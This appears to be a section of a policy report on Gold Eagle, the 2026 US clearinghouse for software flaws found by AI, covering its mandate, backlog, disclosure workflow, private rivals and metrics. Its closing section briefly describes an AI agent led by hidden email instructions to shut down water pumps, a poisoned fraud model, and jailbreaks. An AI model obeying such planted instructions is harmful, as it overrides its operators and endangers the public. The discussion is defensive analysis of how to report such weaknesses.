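Several government agencies take part in a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The rules, published in 2017, generally favor disclosure. But the NSA runs the secretariat, individual decisions are secret, and officials have not said whether flaws found during a model review go through the process. The June order calls for limits on how the government may use a developer's model. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether those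 limits stop the NSA from using the model to prepare its own attacks.

The December disclosures are the best evidence against the worry that the NSA would keep the weaknesses secret so it could exploit them for longer. It told its own side to switch faster, and the companies then announced the weaknesses. A sceptic could answer that the warning went first to American networks, and that foreign targets that don't switch will stay readable. But two companies know the methods and can publish them, so the NSA cannot keep them secret by itself.

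A flaw in a single product would be a harder test, because few people would know about it. Developers could reduce the risk by reporting such flaws to the product's maker and the government at the same time. The maker could then start on a fix regardless of what the NSA decided.

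## The Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The White House announced it on July 14, 2026, six weeks after President Trump ordered its creation. Companies and agencies report flaws, and Gold Eagle's staff and software remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and help developers fix the most dangerous ones first. Companies take part voluntarily, according to the law firm K&L Gates' client note *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw.

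### More flaws than people can fix

Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Athena, a system from the security firm Chainguard, confirmed more than a dozen in one project during a six-hour run with Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most would have let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer without logging in. The project was open source, so anyone can read and reuse its code. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and companies build it into their products.

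*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos had found, which a community bank could not do.

The public catalogues are falling behind too. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity to entries in the CVE catalogue. By October 30 it had received 91,687 new entries for the year and analysed 42,858 of them, or 47%, according to *Let's Talk About Black October* (2026), a blog post by the software company Gradle. If that count and the one for November 13 are comparable, people disclosed about 600 flaws a day between those dates.

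Repairs are even slower. In July, Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, looked at Anthropic's public record of flaws its models had found. She wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that software makers had patched 97, or about 6%, of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported. She also complained that Anthropic had stopped updating its count of fixes in May, so the true share may have been higher.

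Attackers often exploit flaws before a fix exists. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after the first attacks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, followed this pattern in October. Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempted attack on October 17, and the fixes came out on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked a day early. The EU's cyber response team told organisations that couldn't patch to take their PHP applications offline, and dozens of public websites were unavailable for hours, according to Gradle.

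Outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple in mid-November, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that the rush to patch was partly to blame. A water utility therefore has good reason to test a fix before installing it on its pump controllers, even though testing delays the patch.

The totals probably overstate the danger, because attackers exploit only some of the disclosed flaws. Cisco's security researchers titled their autumn review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation". In November, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to the PHP flaws. But even if discoveries slow down, somebody must still work through the tens of thousands of reports already received.

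### The mandate and who does what

Section 2(d) of the June order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't all scan the same code, find and confirm flaws itself, decide which repairs come first, and help distribute the patches. Under the text published by the White House, the secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, another law firm's note, describes them all as members of the clearinghouse, but the order leaves the Treasury in charge.

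CISA contributes the most experience. Its coordinated disclosure program already connects people who find flaws with the companies that can fix them, and in an August 14 fact sheet it said it helps run Gold Eagle. The NSA's role is less clear. The July announcement from the White House (2026) credits the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, but doesn't name the NSA. The agency could help set priorities, since it may know which products foreign hackers are targeting.

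Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation, helped build the platform that receives the reports. The institute also operates the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts have handled vulnerability reports for decades. They use the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CISA planned to launch a new version, VINCE-NT, on September 17 and to require it for all reports to CISA after November 17, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. Journalists on the July press call wrote the platform's name as "VINTS", which probably refers to VINCE-NT.

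The day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained who would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. CISA's fact sheet mainly addressed the last question. According to ExecutiveGov, Gold Eagle is an additional channel and the existing program continues. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's instruction: "for traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE".

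The clearinghouse will also search for flaws itself. A senior White House official told reporters that it would use closed models such as Mythos and that engineers from industry and government would work together on fixes (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

### One flaw's route through VINCE

Suppose a bank's security team asks an AI model to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a specially made file causes the library to write data outside the memory set aside for it, which could let an attacker take over the computer. Three volunteers maintain the library, which is used in the bank's mobile app, a hospital's scan viewer, and a water utility's remote-access program.

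This example is invented, but a similar real flaw came to light in October. It was in Brotli, a compression library bundled with Node.js, which is widely used to run web services. Many companies therefore had the flawed code without having chosen it.

The bank could write to the volunteers directly, as most people who find flaws do. CERT/CC steps in mainly when that isn't enough. CERT/CC says its analysts consider whether the maker has failed to respond, typically for about two weeks, whether the flaw affects several makers, and whether it could cause damage nationwide. This flaw affects many makers, so the bank has a good reason to use VINCE. It can report anonymously, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits a reporter's part in the discussion.

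The bank sends the harmful file, the version of the library it tested and the model's explanation. In *Insights into the CVD Process*, Bean (2026), who leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that supports CISA's program, explains that besides receiving such reports, analysts also collect flaws from public sources and from CISA's own analysis.

Next they look for duplicates in the CVE catalogue and in old cases. Two other companies have reported problems in the same library that week. One reported a crash and the other a leak of private data, but both problems come from the same few lines of code, so an analyst merges the three reports. Gold Eagle's software is supposed to do much of this sorting automatically. If it merges two different flaws by mistake, the volunteers may fix one and never hear about the other.

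To validate the report, the analyst opens the file with the latest version of the library on an isolated computer. The library crashes as the bank described. Many AI reports fail at this stage, for example because the weak code never runs in practice or because an attacker would already need full control of the machine to reach it.

The flaw ranks high because an attacker only has to send someone a file, and because many products include the library. It would rank higher if the FBI or the NSA knew that a criminal group was already exploiting the flaw.

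The analyst then opens a case in VINCE and puts the bank in touch with the volunteers. The makers of the scan viewer and the remote-access program can join the case too, so that they have updates ready on the day the fix comes out. But every extra participant makes a leak more likely, so the analyst has to decide how many makers need the head start.

One volunteer writes the patch and the other two test it. Anyone can watch an open-source project's code change. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. An embargo, the agreed period of silence before an announcement, therefore protects users less than it used to. The volunteers would be wise to prepare the patch in private and release it immediately, instead of leaving it in the public code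 until their next scheduled version. Embargoes can also fail through simple mistakes. In October, people posted unpatched flaws in the core of Linux to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

When the new version of the library is ready, the flaw gets a CVE number and a public notice that lists the affected versions. The bank updates its app that night. The hospital and the utility must wait for their suppliers to release products with the repaired library, and the utility must then wait for a day when it can stop its pumps. Until then, it could switch off file transfers in the remote-access program.

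The utility may hear about this from its ISAC. WaterISAC told members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass on information relevant to water systems. Members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly.

### A queue with too few analysts

Analysts can quickly fall behind when more reports arrive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten analysts each check four reports per working day, or 40 in total. While 30 reports arrive each day, nobody waits long. If AI models raise that number to 100, the backlog grows by 60 reports a day and reaches 3,000 after 50 working days. A new report would then wait 75 working days, or 15 weeks, because the analysts still check only 40 a day.

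| Situation | Reports to check per day | Analysts' capacity per day | Backlog after 50 working days | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 40 | None | Little or none |
| With AI, no filtering | 100 | 40 | 3,000 | 75 working days |
| Software removes half as duplicates or errors | 50 | 40 | 500 | 12.5 working days |
| The same software, three more analysts | 50 | 52 | None | Little or none |

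Filtering software that removes half the reports cuts the backlog by five-sixths, but the queue still grows until the clearinghouse also hires three more analysts. Without the software, it would need to hire 15.

Ranking the reports also helps. If analysts always take the ten most dangerous first, those get an answer within a day or so, however long the queue becomes. But the software may rank a dangerous flaw too low, leaving it to wait with the rest.

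Reports also queue up for the volunteers who write the patches. If they can fix one flaw a week, a dozen flaws from a single six-hour AI run will take them 12 weeks. Hiring more analysts would get the reports to them sooner but would not speed up the patching.

### What a federal clearinghouse could add

Moussouris, one of Gold Eagle's sharpest critics, also made one of the best arguments for it. She told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse "would convert AI noise into defensive signal" if it checked reports before they reached maintainers, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. In the invented case, the three volunteers would get one confirmed report with a test file instead of three confusing ones.

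The case for government involvement is strongest once a patch exists. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks it is important for the government to tell people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. Officials know something about which industries criminals and foreign governments are targeting, and they can reach operators that volunteer developers have never heard of. They could also publicise patches that users have written for software versions the makers no longer support. Such patches would help a utility with 15-year-old equipment more than another warning to upgrade.

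Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects small operators such as towns to benefit most, since they can't find and assess flaws themselves. He told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information would "level the playing field" (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

In 2021, hackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool hidden inside a vast number of products. CyberScoop noted that CISA, companies and others needed months to find and fix the affected software. A clearinghouse that already had a record of which products contained a library could save much of that time.

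Experts are more doubtful about the rest of the mandate. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning only among its participants, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks the clearinghouse could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Moussouris and Lorenc disagree about validation. Lorenc called the worry about false AI reports "probably a bit outdated", because companies have become much better at using models like Mythos to separate real flaws from false ones. Moussouris argued a month earlier that people still did most of the validation, even at Anthropic. Both may be right, since a company with a leading model and skilled staff may now send mostly valid reports, while an amateur with a weaker model may send mostly false ones. Gold Eagle could therefore require less from senders with a good record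 and spend its analysts' time on everyone else.

Ranking vulnerabilities for a whole country is difficult because the right order depends on the organisation. CISA has told federal agencies to prioritise by risk, using four criteria. According to Luta Security, at least two of these depend on the organisation, so no central list can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency equally well. The clearinghouse would do better to report facts, such as whether attackers are using a flaw and which products contain it, and let each operator decide what to patch first.

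### Should the Treasury run it?

Moussouris's main complaint about the Treasury is that it "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships" that researchers and software makers have built with CERT/CC and CISA. People who report flaws have to trust the recipient not to leak, misuse or ignore them. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, which secures AI-written code, argued that Congress had already given this work to CISA and that the administration should restaff the agency and repair its partnerships.

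Supporters of the arrangement can reply that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the Treasury already knew some of the organisations with the most flaws to report. A researcher who finds a flaw also still deals with the VINCE system and its analysts, not a Treasury official. This reply is reasonably good for daily casework but weaker for decisions about money and priorities, where a department that oversees finance may pay more attention to a flaw in banking software than to one in pump controllers.

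The officials industry knew best are also leaving. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response, was leaving in October after nearly six years at the agency, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, is leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security.

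### Are there enough analysts?

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to handle a program of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff, which would partly address the shortage.

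The institute's plan addresses the right problem, but the calculation suggests that software alone may not be enough. Geller (2026) described CISA's hiring in September in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. That hiring may help a little, but CERT/CC's analysts work for Carnegie Mellon, so a new employee at CISA doesn't shorten their queue unless the two organisations divide the cases differently.

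Gold Eagle could also take fewer cases. Moussouris advised the government not to "boil the ocean", and Lorenc expects people to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national coordination rather than as the first place to report. A small team might keep up if Gold Eagle took only flaws like the one in the compression library, which affect many makers in several sectors.

### A store of unfixed flaws

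A database of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be valuable to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris asked why anyone would break into more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

CERT/CC has always had to store unfixed flaws, so the risk isn't new, but a much larger collection is a better target. According to The Record, an official told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle's administrators were creating a way to share information about flaws without leaks. Moussouris recommends strict limits on access and a plan for responding to a break-in. Storing working attack code separately from the written reports and deleting it once most users have the patch would also help.

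Stolen reports would still help attackers who can find flaws with their own models, because they would get a list that experts had already checked and ranked, which would save them most of the work.

Federal agencies have had their own security failures. Moussouris cites a case in which access keys to CISA's cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau also had a breach in November 2026, though no public evidence connects it to Gold Eagle.

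### The private clearinghouses

Three private schemes started within about a month of Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, created Akrites to coordinate disclosure. Chainguard's Athena organises the findings of AI scans, and Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, sells fixes. Anthropic added a free scanner for open-source maintainers in October, according to *Claude Helps Secure Open Source as Anthropic Offers Free Vulnerability Scanning* (Paganini, 2026). California has its own AI cyber defense program, which covers state systems and critical infrastructure.

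Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here", because companies were doing a great job. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy official at Homeland Security, saw no clear need for a new clearinghouse when the government could give existing ones more money. Luta Security adds that another overlapping scheme does little to reduce duplication. A researcher who finds one flaw might now report it to Akrites, Gold Eagle and the software's maker, and the same three volunteers could receive all three reports.

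CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts and doesn't replace them. That doesn't settle who should report flaws to whom, but it leaves the groups free to agree on an answer. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the private schemes, hopes they can all work together and imagines a flowchart showing whom to tell about each flaw and in what order. Nobody would lose much by agreeing on one, and it would spare maintainers many repeated reports.

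Private schemes also leave gaps that companies have little reason to fill. A rural hospital may not be able to pay for Lightwell's fixes, and none of these companies can order secret intelligence about a foreign hacking campaign. But a maintainer may trust another open-source group more than a government that also breaks into computers. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI can't replace a process built on people and trust. Red Hat has a product to sell, but Moussouris, who doesn't compete with it to provide patches, gives trust the same importance.

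Trust also depends on legal protection. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, warned that firms may not report unfixed flaws until they know how the law protects them. The White House official conceded that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has renewed only for short periods.

### How to tell whether it works

In July the White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but did not say how many. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the program would achieve. In Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), an October interview, Chris Butera of CISA discussed how it was coordinating the discovery of flaws.

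The number of reports received would be a poor measure of success because it will rise as AI models improve, whatever the clearinghouse does. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that "nobody will ever know if this helped" without a baseline. She wanted the government to record one before the clearinghouse started and then track how many flaws makers fix, how long they take and how often the same flaws return.

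Her measures would work best if the clearinghouse divided the time into stages. In the invented case, it could publish how many days passed before an analyst confirmed the flaw, how many more before the volunteers had a patch, and how many more before the suppliers shipped it. If the first stage takes most of the time, Gold Eagle needs more analysts. If the second does, Gold Eagle should pay maintainers or lend them engineers.

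The figure that matters most to critical sectors is the share of operators that have installed a fix by the time attacks begin. It is also the hardest to get, because utilities don't have to report their patching. CISA could estimate it for equipment connected to the internet, using its free scans of companies' systems.

If Gold Eagle takes on the hardest cases, such as flaws in code that hundreds of products share, its repairs will take longer than average even if it does excellent work. It should therefore compare its repair times with those for similar flaws before July 2026. A public account of one emergency, such as the PHP flaws in October, would also be useful because it could show when the government first heard of the flaws, whom Gold Eagle warned and whether anyone patched sooner as a result.

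### Flaws in AI systems themselves

Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds, most of which are in ordinary software. The June order refers only to "software vulnerabilities", and the July announcement doesn't discuss weaknesses in AI models. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets as well as traditional computing.

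AI systems contain a lot of ordinary software, which should fall within that scope. If the program that loads a hospital's scan-reading model lets an outsider run commands, the program's maker can patch it like any other software. The water utility's AI agent is a less certain case. If hidden instructions in an email can make the agent shut down pumps, the supplier could limit what it is allowed to do, and an analyst might well treat that limit as a software fix. But the model would still follow instructions from strangers, which is the underlying weakness.

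Gold Eagle is poorly suited to the slowly poisoned fraud model. The model's code has no error, so a scanner would find nothing and other banks would have no patch to install. Victims of such an attack would do better to use CISA's incident form because, according to Wiley's note, Gold Eagle is separate from the channels for reporting active incidents.

Jailbreaks are hard to handle at almost every stage of the process. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, which makes duplicates hard to recognise. A prompt may work only three times in 20, so one failed test doesn't prove the report wrong. The developer may have to retrain the model to fix the weakness, which can open new gaps. Publishing the prompt would help attackers use it against open models, because nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

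Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop that some existing channels could probably serve for AI threats, but that policymakers still had much to learn about how those threats differ. Officials could start by stating whether Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws in AI models. Until they do, a bank that finds a jailbreak in a supplier's chatbot should tell the model's developer first, since only the developer can change the model.
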